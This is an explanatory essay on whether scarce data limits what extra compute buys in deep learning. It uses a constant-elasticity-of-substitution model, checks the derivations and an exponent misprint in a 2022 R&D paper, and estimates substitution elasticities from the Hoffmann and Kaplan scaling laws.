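# Whether scarce data limits what more compute buys in deep learning: the constant-elasticity model of data and compute

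## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Deep learning is a way of building computer programs from data. A programmer sets up a neural network, a large formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes those numbers a little at a time until the network's predictions fit a set of examples. Training requires data and computing power, or compute. Since the early 2010s, developers have built better systems by using steeply rising amounts of compute.

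Most of the evidence on what compute buys comes from fields with plenty of data. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that the error of language models falls along a power law as compute grows, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about the same proportion. The law holds when neither the size of the model nor the amount of text is the bottleneck, a condition the researchers could usually meet because they could draw text from the internet. The condition may fail in the study of protein structure, where a single example can take long and expensive laboratory work. The return to compute may therefore be lower where data is scarce than the return measured where data is plentiful, and how much lower depends on how well compute can substitute for data.

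### Where the question arose

The question arose in a paper about economic growth, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) asked how the pace of discovery would change if scientists in many fields adopted deep learning. To answer that, they needed to know how strongly research output responds to compute, so they studied two computer-vision tasks: image classification, where a model names the object in a picture, and object detection, where it must also locate the object.

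They collected 151 models published between 2012 and 2021 (their data appendix counts 148, and the regressions use 136). The classification benchmark was ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, and the detection benchmark was MS COCO, with 2.5 million labelled objects in 328,000 images. They estimated each model's training compute and scored the research team's skill with their own neural network, which predicts citations and journal quality from the researchers' track records. They measured output as the model's improvement over the standard baseline in its literature. A 1% increase in compute was associated with a rise of between 0.11% and 0.25% in the rate of technical progress, depending on the task and the specification.

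The regressions don't include the amount of data as an input, only a yes-or-no marker for models that trained on extra images. Compute varies about ten-thousandfold among the classifiers, but most of them trained on the same set of images, so we can't tell from this sample how a shortage of images would affect the return to compute.

Besiroglu and colleagues address this gap late in the paper, using protein folding as their example. They claim that if data and compute are "gross complements" (roughly, inputs that replace each other poorly), extra compute will improve results less where data is scarce than where it is abundant. They express this in a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) model, a formula for output from two inputs in which the ease of replacing one with the other is the same at every mix. They then give two replies to this concern. First, scaling laws, the fitted curves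 that relate a model's error to its size and its data, suggest that developers can make up for missing data by training larger models. Second, economically important fields will attract investment in data, through simulation, synthetic datasets, sensors and faster measuring instruments, so shortages should be short-lived. They think the vision result "might very well generalize".

Neither reply includes a measurement of how well compute replaces scarce data. The scaling law they rely on comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which fitted it to over 400 models trained on text, and Besiroglu and colleagues concede that text is abundant. The reply about investment is a forecast of where money will go. The CES model is presented as an illustration, with no estimated numbers. Estimating them requires some terms from machine learning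 and economics.

### Compute, data and loss

A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and N is how many there are. A straight line, y = ax + b, has two parameters, a and b, while Chinchilla, the language model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained at DeepMind, has 70 billion.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The corpus that Kaplan and colleagues used had 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 tokens per word. In other fields, the unit of data might be an image or a protein.

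Two counts of data are easy to confuse. Unique data (U) is the amount of distinct data available, and tokens trained (D) is the number of units the network processes during training, including repeats. A model that goes through ImageNet ten times, for example, has 1.28 million images of unique data and processes 12.8 million. Kaplan and colleagues use D for the size of the dataset, while Hoffmann and colleagues use it for the number of tokens a model has seen. The two counts are equal if a model reads all of its data exactly once, but when data is scarce, developers repeat it, which makes tokens trained larger than unique data.

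Loss measures how badly a model predicts. For a language model, it is the average, over tokens, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, the loss on it is 0.69; at one tenth, it is 2.30. No model reaches zero loss on real text, because the words so far never fully determine the next one. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the lowest possible loss on their text at 1.69. The reducible loss is the amount above that minimum, which a larger model or more data could remove. For a model with a loss of 2.00 on the same text, it is 0.31.

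Training compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For transformers, the network design behind most language models, there is a simple approximation:

C = 6ND

The 6 in 6ND is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token, as Kaplan and colleagues explain. To predict from one token, the network multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. A toy network with 1,000 parameters and 10,000 training tokens thus needs about 60 million operations. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, needed about 5.9 × 10²³. Hoffmann and colleagues checked the approximation against a full count for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the full count was 0.99 to 1.10 times 6ND.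 *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the approximation.

Vision models need a separate method for estimating training compute. Besiroglu and colleagues counted the operations in one forward pass through the network, tripled that number to include the work of correcting the network's weights, and multiplied by the number of images processed. Alternatively, they multiplied the number of chips by the training time and each chip's peak speed, and assumed, as a reasonable guess, that training used 30% of that speed.

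The formula also shows that compute and data aren't separate ingredients, since processing each token uses compute. Suppose a developer has already used all the available unique data. Within C = 6ND, more compute can then go only into more parameters or more passes over the same data. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) writes this as 6 × N × U × (1 + R), where U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats. With a billion unique tokens and a billion parameters, a single pass takes 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. If compute doubles, the developer can train a model with two billion parameters, make a second pass over the data, or combine smaller increases in both. The return to compute with data held fixed is the gain from these larger models and extra passes.

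The compute-optimal split between model size and training tokens is the one that gives the lowest loss for a given compute budget. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in roughly equal proportion. Their work led to a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, which is exactly the ratio for their model Chinchilla. The rule is a rough calibration and, as *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses, it is optimal only for training loss at a fixed training budget. A developer is data-limited when there is less unique data than the compute-optimal split would use. For example, a developer with Chinchilla's compute budget but only 100 billion unique tokens would be badly data-limited, because the split calls for 1.4 trillion. When a model has too little data for its size, "additional parameters are undertrained", according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026).

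### How easily one input replaces another

A production function is a rule for calculating output from inputs. A bakery could use one to calculate how many loaves it can bake per day from its flour and oven hours. Here the output is a model's performance, and the inputs are data and compute.

"The return to compute" can mean its marginal product or its elasticity. The marginal product is the absolute gain in performance from one more unit of compute, and the elasticity is the percentage gain from 1% more compute. Suppose a model scores 80 on a test with 10 units of compute, and 81 with 11 units and the same data. The marginal product is 1 point, and the elasticity is about 0.125, because 10% more compute raised the score by 1.25%. In a field with less data, the same increase in compute might raise the score from 8 to 8.1. The marginal product is then a tenth as large, but the elasticity is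 the same. This distinction matters for the 2022 paper because its regressions estimate an elasticity, while its claim about scarce data concerns a marginal product.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. Suppose a laboratory gradually gives up data and adds just enough compute to keep performance constant. The rate of exchange is the extra compute needed to make up for one lost unit of data, and it normally rises as data grows scarcer. The σ between data and compute is the percentage change in the ratio of compute to data, at constant performance, per 1% change in that rate. If the laboratory can raise the ratio by 2% before the rate rises by 1%, σ is 2 and replacement is easy. If it can raise the ratio by only 0.5%, σ is 0.5.

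At one extreme, σ = 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions. A bicycle takes one frame and two wheels, so a workshop with ten frames and two wheels can build only one bicycle. At the other extreme, σ is infinite and the inputs are perfect substitutes. A sack of flour from one mill, for example, can always replace a sack from another, however little of the other is left. Neither extreme fits deep learning well. A network with no data has nothing to learn from, whatever its size, but some substitution does happen, since Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach the same loss with fewer examples.

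The dividing line between the extremes is σ = 1. Economists call two inputs gross complements when σ is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1; the case of exactly 1 is called Cobb-Douglas. To see why the line matters, suppose a CES rule weights data and compute equally and doubles output when both inputs double. Suppose also that data stays at 1 unit while compute rises from 1 unit to 100.

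| σ between data and compute | Output with 1 unit of compute | Output with 100 units | Ceiling as compute keeps growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 (gross complements) | 1 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | 10 | none |
| 2 (gross substitutes) | 1 | 30.25 | none |
| infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1 | 50.5 | none |

If data and compute are gross complements, the fixed stock of data limits how far more compute can raise output. At σ = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in compute achieves nearly all of the possible gain. Output has no such limit if they are gross substitutes, so a developer with enough compute can match any other developer's output.

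Diminishing returns don't show whether data and compute are gross complements or gross substitutes, because returns diminish in both cases. Kaplan and colleagues found that returns diminish when either model size or data stays fixed while the other grows, which is consistent with either. In the row with σ = 2, where the inputs are gross substitutes, the second unit of compute adds 0.46 to output and the hundredth adds 0.28. Finding σ requires measuring how fast the returns fall and, ideally, varying both inputs.

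### The other σ in the 2022 paper

Besiroglu and colleagues estimate σ for researchers and compute, not for data and compute. Their main model assumes that this labour–compute σ equals 1. They tested the assumption by re-estimating σ on 10,000 resamples of their data, and the values clustered tightly around 1. The test relies on an approximation that is accurate near 1, so it would be less trustworthy if the true value were far from 1. A few pages later they use the same letter for data and compute, and a quick reader could easily mistake this estimate for evidence that σ equals 1 there too, which is the Cobb-Douglas case.

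Estimates of the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and compute are not estimates of σ between data and compute. A team can use compute in place of labour by replacing an engineer's judgment about training settings with an automatic search over hundreds of runs, but the search produces no new data, such as protein structures. Even for labour and compute, the value of σ is unsettled. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on four AI firms and got 2.58 when they counted raw compute, but −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they counted the number of near-frontier experiments that the compute could run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses σ for substitution between different research tasks and assumes it is below 1.

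## Deriving the return to compute from the CES model

Besiroglu and colleagues claim that extra compute improves results less where data is scarce, if data and compute are gross complements. The claim follows from a formula, so we can check it with a little calculus. Their condition is exactly right if the "return" to compute means an elasticity, but if it means the marginal product, scarce data can lower the return even when data and compute are gross substitutes.

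### The formula and its symbols

A general form of the CES model for data and compute is

P = [ζD^ρ + ηC^ρ]^(ν/ρ)

P is performance, C is training compute, and D is the amount of unique data available, not the number of tokens trained on. ζ (zeta) and η (eta) are positive weights that set how much each input counts. Their values depend on the units used. For example, a laboratory that starts counting its proteins in thousands has to change ζ to get the same performance from the formula. It is convenient to choose units in which the two weights add up to 1.

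The substitution parameter ρ (rho) measures how easily compute replaces data. It equals (σ − 1)/σ, so it is −1 when σ is 0.5, and 0.5 when σ is 2. The last symbol, ν (nu), measures returns to scale. When data and compute both rise by 1%, performance rises by about ν%. The formula in the 2022 paper has no ν, which is equivalent to setting ν = 1, so doubling both inputs doubles performance.

The formula raises each input to the power ρ, takes the weighted sum, and raises that sum to the power ν/ρ. With ν = 1 and equal weights, the result is an average of the two inputs. At ρ = 1 it is the ordinary average, so 10 units of data and 100 units of compute give a performance of 55. At ρ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which stays closer to the smaller input and gives 18.2. At ρ = 0 the formula is undefined because it divides by zero, but as ρ approaches 0 the result approaches D^(νζ) × C^(νη), the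 Cobb-Douglas case, which gives 31.6. The lower σ is, the more the result depends on the scarcer input.

The formula also shows in what sense σ is constant. The rate of exchange between compute and data equals the marginal product of data divided by the marginal product of compute, which works out to

rate of exchange = (ζ/η) × (C/D)^(1/σ)

A 1% rise in this rate therefore corresponds to a σ% rise in the ratio of compute to data, whatever the mix of inputs. If the two inputs have equal weights and there are 10 units of data and 100 units of compute, the rate is 100 when σ is 0.5, 10 when σ is 1, and about 3.2 when σ is 2.

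### The marginal product of compute

Write M for the weighted sum inside the brackets, ζD^ρ + ηC^ρ, so that P = M^(ν/ρ). The marginal product of compute is the derivative of P with respect to C while D stays fixed. By the chain rule, it is the derivative of the outer power multiplied by the derivative of M:

∂P/∂C = (ν/ρ) × M^(ν/ρ − 1) × ηρC^(ρ − 1)

The two ρ's cancel, which leaves

∂P/∂C = νηC^(ρ − 1) × M^(ν/ρ − 1)

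This is always positive, so more compute always helps. To see how data affects the gain, differentiate again, this time with respect to D:

∂²P/∂C∂D = ν(ν − ρ) × ζη × (CD)^(ρ − 1) × M^(ν/ρ − 2)

Every factor here is positive except possibly ν − ρ, so the expression has the same sign as ν − ρ. If ν is greater than ρ, less data lowers the marginal product of compute.

In the 2022 paper's case, ν = 1, so ν − ρ = 1 − ρ = 1/σ, which is positive at every finite σ. Scarce data therefore lowers the marginal product of compute whether σ is 0.5, 2 or 10. The effect vanishes only when compute is a perfect substitute for data. The paper's condition, σ < 1, is sufficient for its conclusion but not necessary.

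Under constant returns, the marginal product of compute depends only on the ratio of compute to data. Removing nine tenths of the data therefore has the same effect on it as multiplying compute by ten. Both lower it, because extra compute has diminishing returns at every finite σ.

This is easy to miss because economists don't use "complements" only for gross complements. They also call two inputs complements if more of one raises the marginal product of the other. With constant returns, data and compute are complements in this sense at any finite σ, even when they are gross substitutes. The paper's inequality describes how data affects the marginal product of compute, but the paper gives it the condition for gross complements.

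Constant returns are a strong assumption, though. When ν is below 1, the requirement that ν exceed ρ becomes

σ < 1/(1 − ν)

At ν = 0.9, σ must be below 10, which is a weak requirement. At ν = 0.5 it must be below 2, and at ν = 0.2 below 1.25. As ν approaches 0, the requirement approaches the paper's condition.

Losing data affects the return to compute in two opposite ways. The extra compute has less data to work with, which lowers the gain. But performance also starts lower, and when returns to scale diminish, improvements come more easily from a low level than from a high one. If compute is a good enough substitute for data, the second effect is larger. For example, with ν = 0.5, σ = 4, equal weights and 100 units of compute, cutting data from 100 units to 10 raises the marginal product of compute from 0.025 to 0.030.

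The regressions in the 2022 paper leave out the amount of data, so they cannot be used to estimate ν, but their compute elasticities of 0.11 to 0.25 suggest it could be well below 1. If performance responded about as strongly to data as to compute, which is only a guess, ν would be between about 0.2 and 0.5. Scarce data would then lower the marginal product of compute only if σ were below a threshold of about 1.3 to 2.

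### The compute elasticity

The elasticity is the marginal product multiplied by C and divided by P. Most of the terms cancel:

compute elasticity = νηC^ρ / (ζD^ρ + ηC^ρ)

The fraction is compute's share of the weighted sum M, and ν scales it. When data shrinks, only the D^ρ term in the denominator changes. If ρ is negative (σ < 1), D^ρ grows and the elasticity falls. If ρ is positive (σ > 1), D^ρ shrinks and the elasticity rises. At σ = 1, the elasticity is νη regardless of the amount of data. So for every positive ν, scarce data lowers the compute elasticity if and only if σ is below 1.

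The 2022 regressions estimate this kind of elasticity because they relate the logarithm of progress to the logarithm of compute. With both vision tasks pooled, the coefficient on compute is 0.145, or 0.176 when the regression includes a time trend. The equation is Cobb-Douglas, so it gives every model the same elasticity.

The paper's condition is therefore the right one, but its inequality compares marginal products when it should compare elasticities. The question was whether the regression results would carry over to fields with less data, and those results are elasticities.

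Besiroglu and colleagues derive the same fraction for compute and scientists, where it is the share of spending that a competitive research sector devotes to compute. For data and compute, it is the share of the combined budget that a cost-minimising developer would spend on compute. If data and compute are gross complements and data is scarce because it is expensive, that share is small.

### A worked example

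If both weights are 1/2, ν is 1, and a developer has 100 units each of compute and data, then performance is 100 at every σ, and the marginal product and elasticity of compute are both 0.50. Now suppose the developer has only 10 units of data.

| σ between data and compute | Performance with 10 units of data | Marginal product of compute | Compute elasticity | Ceiling as compute keeps growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
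| 0.5 (gross complements) | 18.2 | 0.017 | 0.09 | 20 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 31.6 | 0.16 | 0.50 | none |
| 2 (gross substitutes) | 43.3 | 0.33 | 0.76 | none |

For example, in the row where σ is 0.5, ρ is −1. The weighted sum M is 0.5/10 + 0.5/100, or 0.055, so performance is 1/0.055, or 18.2. Compute contributes 0.005 of that sum, so the elasticity is 0.005/0.055, or 0.09. Multiplying the elasticity by performance and dividing by compute gives the marginal product, 0.017, about a thirtieth of its value before the cut.

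The marginal product falls in all three rows. The elasticity falls in the first, stays the same in the second and rises in the third. At σ = 2, then, extra compute raises performance by fewer points in the data-poor field, but by a larger percentage. Suppose the developer doubles compute from 100 units to 200. With 100 units of data, performance rises from 100 to 145.7, a gain of 45.7 points, or 46%. With 10 units of data, it rises from 43.3 to 74.9, a gain of 31.5 points, or 73%.

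At σ = 0.5, the two measures agree. With 100 units of data, doubling compute raises performance by a third, from 100 to 133.3. With 10 units of data, doubling compute raises performance by less than 5%, from 18.2 to 19.0.

The elasticity feeds directly into the paper's forecast for the economy. In its growth model, the long-run growth rate of productivity is

(β + γ)n / (1 − β − θ)

where β is the elasticity of research output to capital (for deep learning, to compute), γ its elasticity to scientists' skill, θ the help that existing knowledge gives to new discoveries, and n population growth. Besiroglu and colleagues set γ to 0.4 and θ to 0.5. If we also keep the ratio of β to γ from the pooled regression and let the population grow by 1% a year, β is about 0.21 and productivity grows by 2.1% a year. That is the low end of their forecast of 2.1% to 2.4%.

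If all research took place in fields where data was scarce, and the scarcity changed β by the same factor as in the example, then at σ = 0.5, β would drop to 0.04 and growth to 0.9%, below the American average of 1.2% since 1948. At σ = 2, β would rise to 0.32 and growth to 3.9%. The tenfold cut in data is arbitrary, and the growth model treats β as fixed, whereas under CES it changes as compute accumulates. Even so, the calculation shows that the paper's main result could disappear or nearly double depending on σ.

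### The ceiling on performance

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so C^ρ shrinks towards zero as compute grows. Only the data term is left, and performance approaches

ceiling = ζ^(ν/ρ) × D^ν

In the example with σ = 0.5, the ceiling is (1/2)^(−1) × 10, or 20. The developer reaches 18, nine tenths of the ceiling, with 90 units of compute, but needs 990 units to reach 19.8.

A ceiling also limits how far compute can make up for lost data. At σ = 0.5, the rate of exchange was 100 units of compute per unit of data, but that rate applies only to small losses. About one more unit of compute makes up for losing a hundredth of a unit of data. No amount of compute can fully make up for losing a whole unit, because the performance ceiling with the remaining 9 units is 18, below the original 18.2.

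The closer σ is to 1, the higher the ceiling and the less it matters in practice. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (an essay with almost the same title as Whitfill and Wu's paper) calculates ceilings for the cognitive labour and compute that go into AI research. Starting from equal amounts and equal weights, it works out how much faster progress could become if labour grew without limit while compute stayed fixed. Progress could become at most 2 times faster at ρ = −1 (σ = 0.5), 4 times at ρ = −0.5 (σ = 0.67), 32 times at ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83), and 1,024 times at ρ = −0.1 (σ = 0.91). The arithmetic is the same for data and compute. The two inputs are gross complements at both σ = 0.5 and σ = 0.91, but at 0.91 the ceiling is so high that a developer might never come near it.

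A reader who commented on the essay objected that such ceilings depend on the starting point. In the reader's example, a world has today's compute but only one AI researcher, who thinks ten times more slowly than a typical one. People there could run the same calculation from "equal" inputs and conclude that no number of brilliant researchers would speed up progress more than about fourfold. Yet real AI companies already progress far more than four times as fast as that one researcher would. The reader added that the CES model is symmetric, so someone with an abacus could use it to conclude, wrongly, that better computers would hardly help.

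The objection is sound, and some algebra shows what is missing. Dividing the ceiling for data and compute by current performance gives

ceiling / current performance = (1 − e/ν)^(ν/ρ)

where e is the current compute elasticity. At σ = 0.5 and ν = 1, an elasticity of 0.09 leaves room for a 10% improvement, an elasticity of 0.50 leaves room for a doubling, and one of 0.90 leaves room for a tenfold gain. The essay's starting point of equal inputs and equal weights amounts to assuming an elasticity of one half. Someone who wants to know how far more compute can take a data-poor field therefore needs two measurements, σ and the present elasticity. The symmetry carries over as well: at σ = 0.5, a developer with 100 units of compute can't get past a performance of 200, however much data arrives.

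Ceilings are also the least trustworthy result of a CES model, because they depend on σ staying the same all the way to infinite compute. The marginal product and the elasticity at a developer's current mix depend only on how the inputs trade off near that mix. The formula is appealing largely because it is mathematically convenient. According to the essay, economists often estimate ρ where the ratio of the inputs varies only about twofold, and nobody has tested the formula across many orders of magnitude.

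### The exponent printed in the paper

Besides omitting ν, equation 20 in Besiroglu and colleagues' paper gives the outer exponent as σ/(1 − σ), which has the opposite sign from the standard exponent, 1/ρ = σ/(σ − 1). As a result, the printed formula gives the reciprocal of the standard performance. With equal weights and 100 units of each input, the standard formula gives a performance of 100 and the printed one gives 0.01. Under the printed formula, doubling both inputs halves performance to 0.005.

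The error carries over into equation 21, an inequality in which the marginal product of compute is lower with little data than with plenty. Each side is ηC^(ρ − 1) multiplied by M to the power σ/(1 − σ) − 1. Both sides also lack the minus sign that differentiating equation 20 as printed produces. Since ηC^(ρ − 1) is the same on both sides, the comparison depends only on M and its exponent, which simplifies to (2σ − 1)/(1 − σ).

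When σ is below 1, less data makes M larger. The exponent is positive for every σ between 1/2 and 1, so the low-data side is larger there and the inequality is false in half of the range for which the paper asserts it. At σ = 0.75, with the inputs of the worked example, the low-data side is about 2.5 times the high-data side. The inequality also fails when σ is above 1, because less data makes M smaller and the exponent is negative.

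With the standard exponent restored, the power on M in equation 21 becomes 1/(σ − 1), and the inequality holds at every finite σ. At σ = 0.75, for example, the marginal product of compute falls from 0.50 to 0.08 when data drops from 100 units to 10.

This is almost certainly a slip, since the paper gives the CES formula for scientists and compute with the correct exponent a few pages earlier. Besiroglu and colleagues left both equations unchanged in their January 2023 revision. The study later appeared in Research Policy, according to Research Professional News' *AI can produce huge benefits in R&D efficiency, finds study* (2024). The slip doesn't affect the regressions, which don't use these two equations, but anyone who fits equation 20 to data as printed will get a model in which compute hurts.

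### How the measure of performance changes the return

Performance has no natural unit, and the return to compute depends on the measure. A researcher can report a classifier's accuracy, its error rate or the odds that it is right, all of which rank models in the same order.

Besiroglu and colleagues use odds in their regressions. They treat accuracy as A/(1 + A), where A is the underlying level of technology, so A equals accuracy divided by the error rate. They measure progress as the change in the logarithm of A. Raising accuracy from 75% to 80% moves the odds from 3 to 4, which counts as 0.29. Raising it from 95% to 96% moves them from 19 to 24, which counts as 0.23, nearly as much for a fifth of the gain in accuracy. In their CES formula, they write P for performance but don't specify the measure. It can't be accuracy, because accuracy stops at 100% and P can grow without limit when σ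 is 1 or more.

Suppose we replace P with another measure that rises whenever P rises. By the chain rule, the marginal products of data and compute are both multiplied by the slope of the new measure against P. The rate of exchange is the ratio of the marginal products, so the slope cancels and σ stays the same. The marginal product of compute is still multiplied by the slope, and the elasticity with respect to compute generally changes too.

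The effect of scarce data on the marginal product of compute depends on how performance is measured. In the example with σ = 2, the marginal product fell from 0.50 to 0.33 when data fell from 100 units to 10. If performance is measured by the square root of P instead, it equals 0.5√D + 0.5√C. Data and compute are now separate terms, and the marginal product of compute is 0.025 at both levels of data. Raising P to any power k multiplies ν by k, so a marginal product that fell with scarce data can stop falling, or even rise. The elasticity is multiplied by k at every level of data, so scarce data still moves it in the same direction. If performance is measured by the logarithm of P, the marginal product responds to scarce data in the same direction as the elasticity. It falls exactly when σ is below 1, so the paper's condition would be right for its inequality too.

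Switching from odds to accuracy can change the results more, because accuracy isn't a power of the odds. If P in the worked example is read as odds, 100 units of each input give an accuracy of 99.0%, and one more unit of compute adds 0.0049 percentage points. With data cut to 10 units and σ = 0.5, accuracy is 94.8%, and one more unit of compute adds 0.0045 points. The cut therefore hardly lowers the marginal product of compute when output is measured as accuracy, although it lowers it by a factor of 30 when output is measured as odds. At σ = 1, the same cut triples the marginal product in accuracy, to 0.015 points. It also triples the elasticity of accuracy with respect to compute, although the elasticity of the odds doesn't change. Extra compute adds little accuracy when data is plentiful because the developer has almost no errors left to remove.

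Error rates behave in a similar way. The paper calls P in equation 20 performance. If P stood for error instead, it ought to fall as inputs rise, and the printed exponent, otherwise a misprint, would be a legitimate choice. That reading still wouldn't make the inequality correct, because the gain from compute, measured as the reduction in this kind of error, is larger with scarce data whenever σ is above 1/2.

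Comparisons between mixes of inputs avoid the problem, because every measure that ranks models in the same order gives the same answer. A developer with 10 units of data needs about 284 units of compute to match one with 100 units of both inputs if σ is 2, and 1,000 units if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, no amount of compute is enough, because the developer with less data can only approach the performance of one with 20 units of each input.

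## Measuring the elasticity of substitution from scaling laws

A scaling law implies an estimate of σ because it predicts the loss for any combination of inputs, and σ depends only on which combinations reach the same loss. The best-known law for language models gives a σ of about 0.74 between model size and tokens trained, which would make them gross complements. But that number depends largely on the choice of formula. Another formula, fitted to similar models, gives a σ of only 0.50 to 0.58 between model size and data.

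Neither figure is the σ between compute and unique data. Getting that σ takes a further step because compute is itself a combination of model size and tokens (C = 6ND).

### Hoffmann's law and its correction

Hoffmann and colleagues varied both inputs, which is necessary to estimate σ. They trained models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one set of runs, they trained each model size for four different lengths, the longest 16 times the shortest. In another, they varied model size within each of nine fixed compute budgets, so smaller models processed more tokens. No run used up the available text, so the number of training tokens is practically the same as the amount of unique data in these experiments.

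They then fitted one formula to all the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the lowest possible loss. The second term, the size term, is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third, the data term, is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. Their estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

These estimates conflict with the same paper's two other methods of finding the compute-optimal split. For Chinchilla's budget, those methods give a best model size of 67 billion and 63 billion parameters, while the fitted formula gives 40 billion. The formula therefore implies about 60 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 for the other methods.

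Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla scaling*, concluded that the fit was at fault. (Besiroglu also led the 2022 paper on research and development, and he co-founded Epoch AI, the research organisation that published the re-fit.) They read a subset of the data points off the published plots, fitted the same formula and obtained

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

With these coefficients, the best model for Chinchilla's budget has about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, very close to Chinchilla. The original coefficients also fit the recovered points poorly, and their confidence intervals were implausibly narrow, because intervals that narrow would have required hundreds of thousands of runs and there were about 400. The re-fit is the better basis for estimating σ, although it relies on points recovered from a graph.

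### From the law to σ

Call the size term X and the data term Y, so X = A/N^α and Y = B/D^β. The rate of exchange is the number of extra parameters that make up for one lost token. It equals the loss reduction from one more token divided by the loss reduction from one more parameter:

rate of exchange = (βY/D) / (αX/N) = (βB/αA) × N^(1 + α) / D^(1 + β)

If α and β are equal, the rate is a constant multiplied by (N/D)^(1 + α). A 1% rise in the ratio of parameters to tokens then raises the rate by (1 + α)%, and σ is 1/(1 + α). If they differ, σ depends on the mix of inputs:

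1/σ = [αX(1 + β) + βY(1 + α)] / (αX + βY)

1/σ is a weighted average of 1 + β and 1 + α, so σ lies between 1/(1 + α) and 1/(1 + β). It is near 1/(1 + α) when data is scarce, which makes the data term large, and near 1/(1 + β) when the model is small. The lowest possible loss, E, does not affect σ, and A and B affect it only through the weights.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is between 0.75 and 0.78 in the original fit and between 0.73 and 0.74 in the re-fit. At Chinchilla's mix of inputs, the re-fit gives 0.737. A σ of 0.9 would require exponents of about 0.11, less than a third of those in the re-fit.

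When the exponents are equal, this law is a CES model. If performance is 1 divided by the reducible loss, then ρ = −α and ν = α. The two exponents in the re-fit are so close that σ hardly changes with the mix of model size and tokens, so a CES model with ρ of about −0.36 and ν of about 0.36 would approximate the law well. These values could be used in the 2022 paper's CES model for model size and tokens, but not for compute and data.

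Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, derive the same formula for σ and report a value of 0.76. They average the two original exponents and apply the equal-exponent formula. This method is exact at the compute-optimal split, where 1% more parameters lowers the loss as much as 1% more tokens. They also quote exponents of 0.18 to 0.25 for three newer families of language models, which imply a σ between 0.80 and 0.85.

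They find a σ of 0.76 but build their economic model on a σ of 0, where the scarcer input alone sets quality. They call this a reasonable approximation, but it changes the prediction for a data-limited firm. At a σ of 0, a firm that has run out of data gains nothing from a larger model, so when computing gets cheaper, it does the same training run and spends less. At 0.76, a larger model would still lower the loss, and cheaper computing could lead the firm to train one.

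### How much the formula decides

No law of this additive form can give a σ of 1 or more. Loss falls with more parameters and more tokens only if α and β are positive, and then 1/(1 + α) and 1/(1 + β) are both below 1. Fitting the law can show how far σ is below 1, but it can't test whether σ is below 1.

Kaplan and colleagues combined the two inputs differently:

L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

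Here N_c and D_c are constants, α_N is 0.076 and α_D is 0.095. The outer exponent only rescales the loss, so σ depends on the exponents inside the brackets. The exponent on data is 1. The exponent on model size is 0.80 if we divide the rounded α_N by the rounded α_D, or 0.74 if we use the paper's rule for how fast data must grow with model size. σ is therefore between 0.50 and 0.58.

The exponents 0.076 and 0.095 describe how loss falls when only one input is limited. If we put them into an additive law like Hoffmann's, with no outer exponent, σ comes out between 0.91 and 0.93. The same single-input curves are therefore compatible with a σ of 0.5 or 0.9, depending on how the formula combines the two inputs. Experiments that vary one input while the other is plentiful can't distinguish these values. That takes runs in which both inputs limit performance, and those runs have little influence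 on the estimate when the form of the formula is fixed in advance.

A more flexible formula would leave the outer exponent free. Hoffmann and colleagues in effect set it to 1, while Kaplan and colleagues tied it to the data exponent. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* also reports that the lowest loss achievable at each compute budget bends away from a power law as budgets grow, a sign that its formula isn't quite right. More generally, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that the form of scaling laws may be an artefact of overly constrained fits.

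| Law | Inputs | Exponents that determine σ | σ between those inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, original fit | model size and tokens trained | 0.34 and 0.28 | 0.75 to 0.78 |
| Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, re-fit | model size and tokens trained | 0.35 and 0.37 | 0.73 to 0.74 |
| Three newer model families, quoted by Hao and Merrill | model size and tokens trained | 0.18 to 0.25 | 0.80 to 0.85 |
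| Kaplan and colleagues, dataset law | model size and dataset size | 0.74 to 0.80, and 1 | 0.50 to 0.58 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, training-time law | model size and training steps | 0.076 and 0.76 | 0.57 to 0.93 |

The last row comes from a second, additive law in the 2020 paper, for models with unlimited data. A training step is one round of adjustments to the parameters. Because the law's exponents differ tenfold, σ varies widely with the mix of inputs, and a CES model would approximate the law poorly.

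Part of the gap between the rows may be real, because "data" means something different in each. In Kaplan's dataset law, it means the size of the dataset. Models could go through the dataset repeatedly, and training stopped before overfitting (learning quirks of the examples that don't carry over to new text) could raise the loss. This measure is closer to unique data than to tokens trained, and closer to the situation of a field that can't get more data.

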